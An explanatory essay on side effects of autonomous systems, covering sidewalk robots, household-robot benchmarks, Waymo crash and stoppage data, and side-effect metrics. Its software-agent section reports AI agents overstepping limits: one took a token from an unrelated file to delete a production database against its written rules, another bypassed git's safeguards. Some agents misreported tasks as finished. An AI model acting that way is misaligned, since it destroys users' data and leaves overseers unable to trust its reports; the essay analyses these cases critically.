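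A robot that only inconveniences a pedestrian can block a wheelchair user. Suppose a pavement is 150 cm wide, a robot is 55 cm wide and a wheelchair is 70 cm wide. If the robot stops against one edge, it leaves 95 cm and the wheelchair can get through. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 47.5 cm on each side. A pedestrian can turn sideways to get past, but the wheelchair user has to turn back or go into the road. A developer who tests the robot only with people on foot would record both stopping positions as safe to pass and miss the problem.

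The robot may detect the wheelchair in both cases but lack the information that a wheelchair needs more room, or that a ramp is the only way up. Designers could add a rule against stopping on ramps, but a robot that loses its connection or gets a wheel stuck would still stop wherever it was. Low speed doesn't remove the risk of a collision, since a blind pedestrian can trip over a stationary robot.

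Cities have mostly responded by limiting how many robots may operate and where. San Francisco capped them at three per company in 2017, and Toronto's council voted in 2021 to keep them off its pavements. A cap helps most pedestrians by making encounters rarer, but it doesn't make an encounter any easier for a wheelchair user.

### Testing household robots before they arrive

Researchers now connect language models to robots so that a person can ask for a chore in ordinary words. The model turns "warm up the soup" into steps such as opening the fridge and switching on the stove. Such a robot can do much more than a robot vacuum, so it can cause damage in many more ways. Most tests of these systems take place in simulated homes, where mistakes do no physical harm.

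*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard. Many of the tasks are dangerous in themselves, and the robot should refuse them. The most cautious system tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions. This is worrying, but it mainly measures obedience to bad requests, and a robot that refused them all could still leave the gas on after cooking dinner.

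*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring side effects. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, including risks created by the robot's own actions. It also checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right moment, before or after a particular step.

In a made-up task that shows why the timing matters, a robot must heat and serve soup, and a dish towel is lying next to the burner.

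1. The robot puts the pot on the stove. A safe robot moves the towel first.
2. It switches on the burner and waits for the soup to heat.
3. It pours the soup into a bowl. A safe robot switches off the burner before it leaves the stove.
4. It carries the bowl to the table, which completes the task.

Suppose the robot leaves the towel by the burner until step 3, then moves it and switches off the burner. At the end, the soup is hot, the stove is off and the towel is out of the way. A test that checks only this final state would give the robot a perfect score, even though the towel lay beside a flame for several minutes. A test that checks each step would count the task as a success but not as a *safe success*, which requires finishing the task and taking every precaution in the right order. If a robot completes 80 of 100 such tasks but takes all the precautions in only 30 of those, its task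 success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 30%.

Lu and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, lacked this kind of awareness. Prompting the models to reason about safety during a task made them safer but often less likely to finish it. Shayegani and colleagues similarly reduced blind pursuit of a goal on desktop computers by telling models to reflect first. The models in both robot studies are now old, and today's may do considerably better. But a newer model doesn't help with hazards that a simulator leaves out, such as a puppy that the designers of a simulated home in 2015 might not have imagined.

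### How the cases differ

| Case | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who is harmed? | Could the robot have observed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared pet waste | Mostly, with a lot of cleaning | The owner's household | Not with the sensors it had; later models use a camera |
| Caught hair | The hair grows back | The owner | It might have registered the jam, but not the person |
| Strained backs and wrists | Sometimes; some strains become chronic | Workers | The shelf-carrying robots couldn't, but the scanners counted every pick |
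| Blocked curb ramp | Yes, unless a car hits the person in the road | A passer-by | It could detect her, but not that the ramp was her only way up |
| Unattended burner (simulated) | Not if the kitchen burns | The household, perhaps neighbors | Yes, if it checked the stove |

Better sensors would have helped most with the pet waste. In the other cases, the machine or the system around it already had at least some of the relevant data. Amazon's scanners could count every pick, and Project Elderwand supplied the number of picks at which to stop.

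Who suffers the harm may matter more for whether a company fixes it. The owners of soiled carpets were iRobot's customers and could switch to another brand, so the company had a commercial reason to develop the camera and offer the guarantee. Ackerman was not the delivery company's customer when she met its robot, and warehouse workers don't choose the machines they work beside. Three cases can't establish a rule, and recognizing dog waste may simply be cheaper than slowing down a warehouse. But a company that learns about side effects only from its customers' complaints will hear much less about harm to other people, such as pedestrians who meet its robots at curb ramps.

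## What side effects do software agents cause on real computer systems?

Software agents can delete files, send emails and spend money, and they can do damage faster than a household robot. The Roomba in Arkansas took about an hour and a half to spread a mess through a house. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the customer database of a small company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to the company's founder.

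### How an agent acts on a computer

Suppose a developer asks a software agent to find out why a website won't start:

1. The developer's instruction goes to the model, along with some standing rules and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder.
3. A program on the developer's computer runs the command, usually with the developer's own permissions.
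4. The program sends the output back to the model as text.
5. The model uses that text to write the next command, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

The text is the model's only source of information. If a folder holds the only copy of a client's wedding photographs, the output in step 4 may include the folder's name and size but nothing about the consequences of losing the photographs.

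In step 3, the computer checks whose account the command comes from, but not whether the command has anything to do with the website. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's tools and messages. By default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can access all the files, passwords and services on the machine. A user who wants help with one folder may therefore give the agent access to everything else.

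A small mistake in a command can do a lot of damage. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation a user got after Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, deleted most of the user's Mac. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash. Deleting the first three items, which are ordinary project folders, would have been a routine clean-up, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder.

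People make typing errors like this too, but a person who deletes things by hand usually looks at them first. An agent may run many commands while its user is doing something else.

Users may miss an agent's mistake even when they are supervising it. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a project's files. The agent proposed a clean-up, and Gaubert approved it without checking the details. Thirty seconds later, all 29 of his active worktrees were gone, along with every change he hadn't yet committed to the project's history. Git, the software that manages these copies, normally blocks the removal of a worktree with uncommitted changes, but the agent had used the option that overrides this protection. The loss is a side effect in the narrow sense, because the agent would presumably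 have passed a test that checked only whether the outdated copy was gone.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, it was using products from three other companies. Cursor is the coding tool that ran the agent, Anthropic made the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says Anthropic operates it. A reader who relied on either report would blame the wrong company for a missing safeguard.

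The most detailed account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a copy of the service in which developers try out changes before customers get them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, so some login detail was presumably wrong.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database's files.
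4. For that it needed a *token*, a string of characters that works like a key. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
5. It sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete`. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.
6. The volume contained the *production* database, meaning the live data that customers were using.

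A few days later, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the command, the stored token and the lack of any confirmation step or undo. Crane is the only first-hand source for the task, the credential mismatch and the nine-second figure.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This fits the other facts, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model produces such an explanation afterwards, largely from the text of the session, and the explanation may be plausible without being true. Gizmodo points out that the reply's most quoted line, an obscene warning in capitals never to guess, is apparently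 one of the agent's instructions. The reply does support Crane's claim that the agent had been given written rules against destructive actions, though they didn't prevent the deletion.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token gave access to. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could choose between several levels of access, and could restrict the narrowest tokens to one environment of one project. PocketOS's token had the widest level, which covers everything in an account. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which level to pick.

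Crane seems to have been wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but right on the more important point that they couldn't be limited to one kind of action, such as editing web addresses. Apart from a login system for outside apps, none of the levels Abdelwahab lists would do this. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But if PocketOS needed to edit the addresses of its live service, it needed a token for production, which presumably would also have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

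### What happened to the backups

PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent backup he could find elsewhere was three months old.

He restored that one, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

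The data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, but they were counting from when the two of them got in touch. PocketOS's customers had been without their recent records for about two days.

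The deletion turned out to be reversible, although neither the agent nor Crane could have known that at the time. On April 13, eleven days before PocketOS's accident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same `volumeDelete` command. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps offsite copies for all its customers, it is unclear why this one couldn't have theirs. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him get his data back.

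When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the system already delayed the deletion by 48 hours so the customer could cancel it. The agent's request went through the API, the interface that programs use, which had no delay. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

This protects the volume, but not everything inside it. Some time after the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost bookings and financial records to a command that ran inside the database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer asked for the same rescue PocketOS had received. The reply on Railway's forum was that the volume was intact and working, so Railway had nothing to restore. An agent with a database password could cause the same loss today, and the 48-hour delay wouldn't help.

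### Other deletions, and how good the evidence is

The PocketOS case is unusually well documented, because the host confirmed the central facts. Three other well-known cases rest on less.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Like PocketOS's agent, Replit's later produced an apology, describing a "catastrophic failure on my part".

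In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 468 files a second, a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000 files. But the story comes from a single post, which has since disappeared from Reddit.

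The weakest case comes from Sweden, where the newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted an entire finished season of the reality show "The Challenge Sverige" weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026) summarizes the dispute that followed in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into its server. The programme director of TV4, which was to broadcast the show, blamed a "human factor" and said no AI agent had acted independently. That statement does not rule out an agent acting on a person's bad instructions.

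| Case | What was lost | Who says an agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A production database, for about two days | The founder, and the host agrees |
| Replit | A live database | Press reports; the company's chief executive responded |
| Project files | 48,218 files | One developer, in a post since deleted |
| Swedish television season | The finished edit; the raw footage survives | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster disputes it |

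TV4's director added that the bigger problem was a backup that didn't work, so editors must cut the season again from the raw footage. Whoever deleted the files, a working backup would have limited the disruption to an afternoon instead of delaying the season until the following year.

These cases can't show how often agents wrongly delete things, because people rarely write about agents that work correctly. People also have an incentive to blame the software for their own mistakes, since that is less embarrassing than admitting them.

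### Damage out of proportion to the problem

PocketOS's agent took drastic action to get around a small obstacle. Shapira and colleagues saw something similar in a controlled setting. They gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and unrestricted access to a command line, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Many of the failures required someone to impersonate the owner or manipulate the agent, so they are security problems rather than side effects.

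One of the failures involved no attacker. An agent trying to keep a piece of information confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client. It didn't reliably check that the secret was gone, and may have protected nothing. Any user who asks an agent to delete a sensitive message could run into the same problem.

In both cases the agent had no direct way to do what it was trying to do, but it could take a much more drastic action. A cautious employee would stop and ask. Shapira and colleagues use a six-level scale of autonomy on which an agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks, and an agent at level 3 can also recognize when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. They place their own agents at level 2, even though the agents had enough access to do serious damage. Two of their six agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the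 model PocketOS was using.

In several cases, an agent also reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the computer did not match the report. An owner who relied on the report would have learned about the damage late or not at all.

Eleven case studies from people who were trying to break the system can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The agents asked for instructions more often than the researchers had expected, even when told to act on their own, but they didn't reliably ask when it mattered.

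### How developers test for destructive actions

AI companies release each major model with a *system card*, a report on the tests they ran beforehand. Tests for destructive actions put the model in a simulated workplace where mistakes do no real harm. For example, the task might be to free up space on a server that holds 40 GB of temporary files and a folder called "old" with last year's invoices. The model passes if it frees enough space and keeps the invoices. Engineers run many such tasks and count how often the model destroys something it should have kept.

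OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. It found the model significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as those involving data loss, unauthorized transactions or excessive access. PocketOS's agent caused data loss and used excessive access when it deleted a database with a token meant for something else. OpenAI has since published cards for newer models, so Astra's result isn't its latest.

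A relative improvement is hard to use without the underlying rate. Halving the rate of destructive actions could mean going from 2 in 100 tasks to 1 in 100, or from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. A company could reasonably give a model access to its live data if the rate were 1 in a million, but not if it were 1 in 100.

On VeriHarm-Bench, the coding benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Sol completed the work but caused harm in about half of the tasks. The rate would be much lower in an ordinary office, but it suggests that an agent better than Sol could still cause many accidents.

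Even a model that destroys nothing in 300 test runs could have a true failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a year would have about ten destructive accidents.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behavior better than that of most earlier Claude models, but reported that it sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic card, the company uses "reckless" to mean ignoring safety constraints that are either explicit or common sense.

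Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during such actions and concluded that the model is aware they are transgressive while it carries them out. If that is right, some of these accidents need a different fix from the puddle car. Its designers could add the missing information that splashing people is bad, but this would not help with a model that already represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway. Anthropic's finding would also help explain why the written rules at PocketOS had so little effect, although that incident involved an older model and nobody has published a similar analysis of it.

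A good "agentic safety" result in these cards doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoids accidental damage. In September 2026, Anthropic's summary of the tests under that heading for Mythos 5.1 covered malicious requests, influence campaigns and attacks through hidden instructions. PocketOS's accident involved none of these, so a model could do very well on all the tests and still delete a customer's database by mistake.

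### Was it the model or the access?

People who discuss these accidents tend to blame either the model, for doing something nobody asked for, or the operator, for leaving credentials for the live database where the model could use them. If the model was the problem, a better one would have kept PocketOS safe even with the same token in the same file. If access was the problem, a token with fewer permissions or a delay before deletion would have saved the data whichever model was running, and would also protect against careless people.

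The April 13 case, in which a customer deleted the wrong volume, is good evidence for the second explanation. The customer's post doesn't mention an AI agent, but the result was the same, with one request erasing the data without confirmation. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) goes further and calls such losses tool failures rather than agent failures. Madden was writing for a company that makes database tools and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the April 13 case supports it.

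The access explanation leaves out how the agent got the token. The agent looked for one, found it in an unrelated file and used it for something its owner hadn't intended, despite written rules against destructive actions. A contractor who did this would get most of the blame, even if the client had been careless with the keys. The choice of model also matters, since *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that some models overstep far more often than others of similar skill.

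Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. PC Gamer reports that when people suggested he was at fault, he compared his situation to paying for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison is fair for Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands, but less fair for Railway, whose documentation warned about the backups. Railway puts more weight on the agent's behavior, though it accepts that its token process was confusing and its API lacked an undo.

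The two explanations are easier to combine than the argument suggests. The model largely determines how often an agent attempts something destructive, and its access determines what each attempt costs. If an agent does *n* tasks a year, attempts a destructive action in a fraction *p* of them, and each attempt costs *L* hours of work, the expected loss per year is

*n* × *p* × *L*

As a made-up example, suppose a company gives its agents 50,000 tasks a year, one in 25,000 leads to a destructive action, and each such action loses the company 200 hours of work, or 400 hours a year in total. A model that takes destructive actions a tenth as often would reduce the loss to 40 hours. Keeping the old model but adding an undo that cuts each loss to one hour would reduce it to 2, though an undo works only if somebody notices in time. Limiting access is also easier to verify, because a company can check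 in an afternoon whether a token can delete a database, whereas it is much harder to check that a model will never try to delete one.

For deletions, then, limiting an agent's access is the better first remedy. PocketOS could have done part of this that same week by replacing the token, without waiting for Anthropic to train a new model. Railway's newer connection offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that agents therefore can't "go rogue" through it is too strong.

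Limits on access help much less when the task requires an action that nobody can undo. An agent that handles a company's correspondence must be able to send emails, and one that books travel must be able to pay. If a user asks the correspondence agent to tell one client about a delay and it emails all 3,000 clients, it has used only the permission it needed, and restoring a backup can't unsend the emails. A limit on the number of recipients would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing one client's contract to another.

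## Why do task scores and crash records miss side effects, and what measures them?

Task scores miss side effects that they don't measure. Suppose an agent needs to tell one client about a delay, but emails all 3,000 clients. A test that checks only whether that client got the message would still give the agent full marks.

Suppose a company tests two delivery robots on 1,000 deliveries each, and someone then walks the routes to look for broken fences and trampled flower beds.

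| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 950 | 950 |
| Task success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Completed deliveries that caused damage | 10 | 200 |
| Deliveries completed without damage | 94% | 75% |

The robots tie on success rate, so the company might buy B, which is cheaper. If B's engineers then let it cut across gardens to save time, its success rate might rise to 97%. B would then rank first, even though it does more damage than before. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found much the same kind of difference between real agents whose models were about equally skilled.

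For cars, companies and regulators also count crashes. Crash counts capture a lot of harm that a count of completed trips would miss, but they cover only one kind of harm.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

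| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the human rate would predict. The reduction was 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

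Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

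Without the second adjustment, which accounts for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, the reduction would be 74%, and injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Omitting it would be unfair to Waymo, since people do fail to report crashes, but Waymo accepts that a national estimate may not fit every city. The figure for serious injuries doesn't depend on this adjustment, and it implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

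In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming that each crash injures at least one person. That assumption is safe, but 841 is an estimate, so "at least" is too strong.

The data are also relevant to whether hard braking by robotaxis endangers the drivers behind them. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, about half of all its injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. So rear-end collisions can make up a high share of Waymo's injury crashes even if it has fewer of them per mile than human drivers. But the category includes both crashes in which someone ran into the Waymo and crashes in which the Waymo ran into someone else.

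Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the data are limited to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Its benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars would do against a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody has good figures for how many miles drunk people drive.

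Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it could not have shown the problem that led California to ban its cars from them. In November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, ordered Waymo off freeways and called its cars an imminent hazard because some had driven into construction zones (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*).

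But the errors these objections point to are probably too small to explain a 95% reduction on city streets in mild weather. The methods have been published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations.

### Why a delayed ambulance doesn't count

Waymo's answers to common questions include one about cars that stop in the road unexpectedly. Waymo says its analysis covers this hazard, because it includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. That is true, but a stopped car can do harm in other ways. Suppose a Waymo stops in a traffic lane:

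- A driver runs into it and is hurt. This counts as an injury crash.
- A driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist. This doesn't count, because Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if it had to report them to NHTSA because the car may have contributed.
- An ambulance waits behind it for 40 minutes, as one did in the San Francisco blackout. This doesn't count, because there was no crash.

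Waymo has a good reason to leave out the injured cyclist. Police records don't list vehicles that made no contact, so counting these crashes only for Waymo would make its cars look worse than human drivers who did the same thing. The rule makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the comparison misses some of the harm the cars cause to other people. Any miles the blocking car drives that day still count as miles without a crash, which very slightly improves Waymo's crash rate.

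### What California's officials knew

According to the California State Assembly, driverless car companies together reported 927 crashes nationwide in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing. Its totals since NHTSA began collecting reports in 2021 are 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Across the country, 218 crashes caused injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and the companies reported two deaths. California's total is probably the highest because so much of the driving takes place there, but calculating crash rates would require the number of miles driven.

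The DMV had no such record of cars that got stuck. According to the Assembly, these incidents had become common, but the DMV knew about them only through social media and news reports. A car that blocked an empty street at 3 a.m. would probably appear in neither. San Francisco's transportation authority had said in January 2023 that most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and that many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car.

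Another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, had better data. It had not originally required detailed reports of incidents other than collisions, but in November 2024 it began to require reports of "stoppage events" (CPUC, 2024). Waymo (2026) explains that these are stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

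Waymo treats its routine stoppage data as confidential, so the city, which has to deal with the stopped cars, can't see where they stop or for how long. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city could identify only 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the blackout. Waymo, which made an exception and released its total, had logged 1,593 stops.

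That ratio exaggerates how much the city missed, because Waymo says the total includes routine waits, such as those at a congested merge. Officials could still tell that something had gone badly wrong by comparing the city's count with the six incidents recorded on the previous Saturday, but they couldn't tell how badly.

More recent figures suggest that collisions can fall while the rate of stops stays the same. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although it drove 18% more miles. Over the same period, its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about 800 times for every collision. The rate of these stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters. Most of the stops probably bothered nobody, but someone who followed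 only the collision rate would conclude that every aspect of the service was getting safer.

### From disengagements to immobilizations

Until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report *disengagements*, which are times when the software detects a failure and switches off or someone has to take over for safety. The California DMV dropped these reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they didn't provide meaningful safety insights. They mixed real failures with precautionary takeovers. A company could have halved its total by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel, which would have made the tests more dangerous. The requirement also didn't cover commercial services, so the largest fleet in the state didn't have to report disengagements on its ordinary passenger trips.

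The rules that California adopted in April 2026 replace disengagement reports with reports on hard braking, system failures, miles driven and *immobilizations*. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane from which a person must drive or retrieve the car. The California DMV requires each report to include:

1. the date and time
2. the latitude and longitude, to four decimal places (about 11 meters)
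3. the vehicle identification number
4. the road's speed limit
5. how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it, either on the scene or remotely
6. what the company tried first, such as the car's own software or remote assistance
7. how the car finally left the lane, for example under a first responder's control or behind a tow truck
8. whether it was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station
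9. whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency
10. whether it had stopped on rail tracks
11. whether other cars from the same company were stuck and blocking a lane within 50 meters at the same time

Companies that test cars without a driver must file these reports every month. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires commercial fleets to file them every quarter. A manufacturer that sells driverless cars to private owners must also report immobilizations, but may leave out the time, the location and the vehicle's number.

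The companies also have to report their miles, so anyone with both reports can calculate a rate. If a fleet has *I* immobilizations in *M* miles, the rate per million miles is

1,000,000 × *I* / *M*

Regulators can also use the reports to calculate how long the cars block traffic. Suppose two companies each drive 10 million miles. One has 40 immobilizations of 5 minutes each, and the other has 10 of an hour each. The first company has four times as many immobilizations per mile, but its cars block lanes for a total of 200 minutes, compared with 600 for the second. A city would probably prefer the first company, so regulators should publish both the number of immobilizations per mile and the total time lanes are blocked.

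One weakness of the new measure is that it apparently counts a stop as an immobilization only if someone drives or retrieves the car. Under that reading, a car that blocks a lane for 25 minutes and then drives off by itself once a remote assistant answers wouldn't count. More than 96% of the stops Waymo logged in the blackout ended with the car driving on. However, the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to move a car, so some companies might report such stops and others might not. CPUC's definition has the opposite problem because it includes stops that inconvenience nobody. The two sets of data would be more useful together if the public could see both.

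The reports also leave out how much harm a delay causes. They record whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, but not how late that vehicle arrived or what happened to the patient. A ten-minute delay may make no difference to someone with a sprained ankle but kill someone whose heart has stopped. Measuring the harm would require combining the company's records with the fire department's arrival times and the hospital's patient outcomes.

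Even then, an investigator would have to estimate when the ambulance would have arrived if the car hadn't been there. SFMTA says that it is hard to separate the effects of the blackout from those of the stranded cars, and that most city records exist to help staff run services, not to evaluate robotaxis. Human drivers also don't file a report when they double-park and block an ambulance, so California could learn how often Waymo's cars are immobilized per million miles and still not know whether human drivers block the same streets more often.

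### Replaying the world without the agent

To measure a system's side effects, researchers can estimate what would have happened if the system had been absent or had acted differently, and compare that with what did happen. In a reference entry on negative side effects, Hernández-Orallo and three co-authors describe this kind of comparison as a recurring theme in attempts to measure them. A city can't rerun a Saturday evening without its robotaxis, but researchers can do so in a simulator.

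*AI Safety Gridworlds* used a simpler method in 2017. Each of its small test worlds has a reward that the agent can see and a performance score that it can't. In the world that tests for side effects, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could move it back. The performance score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. A large gap between the reward and the performance score shows that the agent did well on its task while damaging something its reward left out. But the researchers had to decide in advance that a box in a corner was bad.

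*SafeLife 1.0*, from 2019, measures changes without a separate penalty for each one. Its worlds are based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells on a grid grow, move or die according to fixed rules. An agent might have to build a pattern in one area while green cells live in another. The measurement works roughly as follows:

1. The program saves a copy of the starting grid.
2. It runs the copy without any action by the agent and records how often each type of cell occupies each square.
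3. The agent does its task on the original grid. When it has finished, the program lets that grid run on and makes the same kind of record.
4. The program compares the two records by calculating how much it would have to move, add or remove to turn one into the other.
5. It reports the result separately from the task score.

Suppose 40 green cells would have survived if the agent had done nothing, but only 30 survive after it builds its pattern. The agent has destroyed a quarter of them, whether or not it completed its task.

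The grid has to be compared with one the agent never touched, rather than with its own starting state, because it changes by itself. If a pattern would have drifted across the grid anyway, comparing the end with the start would count that movement as the agent's effect. Averaging over many steps also helps with patterns that flicker or grow at random. In the blackout, similarly, comparing traffic at 6 p.m. with traffic at noon would count jams caused by the dark traffic signals as effects of Waymo's cars.

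SafeLife's method can detect damage nobody predicted, but it doesn't measure whether a change is bad. An agent that cleared away a pattern everyone disliked would get the same kind of penalty. The method also needs a simulator that includes whatever the agent might damage.

### Separate scores in newer tests

Recent tests of AI agents mostly look for specific harms. VeriHarm-Bench, the coding benchmark from 2026, scores the requested work and the damage separately. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work but caused the damage in 72.0% of tasks. A leaderboard that counted only completed work would therefore give it a score of at least 72%, even though it completed at most 28% of the tasks without the damage.

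*Task Success Is Not Enough*, also from 2026, counts unauthorized actions in office tasks separately from success. IS-Bench, the household robot test from 2025, combines safety and success into one safe success rate. A combined rate is convenient for ranking systems but hides why a system scored badly. A robot that does nothing and a robot that always finishes dinner but leaves the gas on would both score zero. Separate figures are more useful to an engineer who has to fix the robot.

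Like the box in the corner, all three tests depend on someone having thought of each harm first. Developers could add a test for software agents that is closer to SafeLife's comparison. They would copy the whole computer before a task, run one copy with the agent and one without, and list every difference. If the user asked for changes to three files and the agent also deleted a folder of invoices, the list would include the deletion even if nobody had thought of invoices. It would also include harmless changes such as temporary files, so a person or another program would have to sort through it. Sorting would be a lot of work, but much less than predicting everything an agent might delete. The test wouldn't capture effects outside the computer, such as what a client does after reading an email meant for someone else.

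### Do fewer injuries outweigh more obstruction?

If Waymo's cars avoid hundreds of injury crashes and occasionally block an ambulance, someone could reasonably argue that the benefit outweighs the harm. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and noted that some medical professionals see such results as a public health breakthrough. Waymo also cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

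A rough calculation supports this argument. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid one serious crash every 4.9 million miles, so they would have avoided about seven over the 33.3 million miles they drove in California from July to September 2026. Obstruction would cancel this benefit if about seven people were seriously injured or killed in those three months because a robotaxi delayed help or caused a crash without being hit. There is no evidence of anything close to that, but this is weak reassurance because no one has been systematically recording what happens to patients whose help is delayed.

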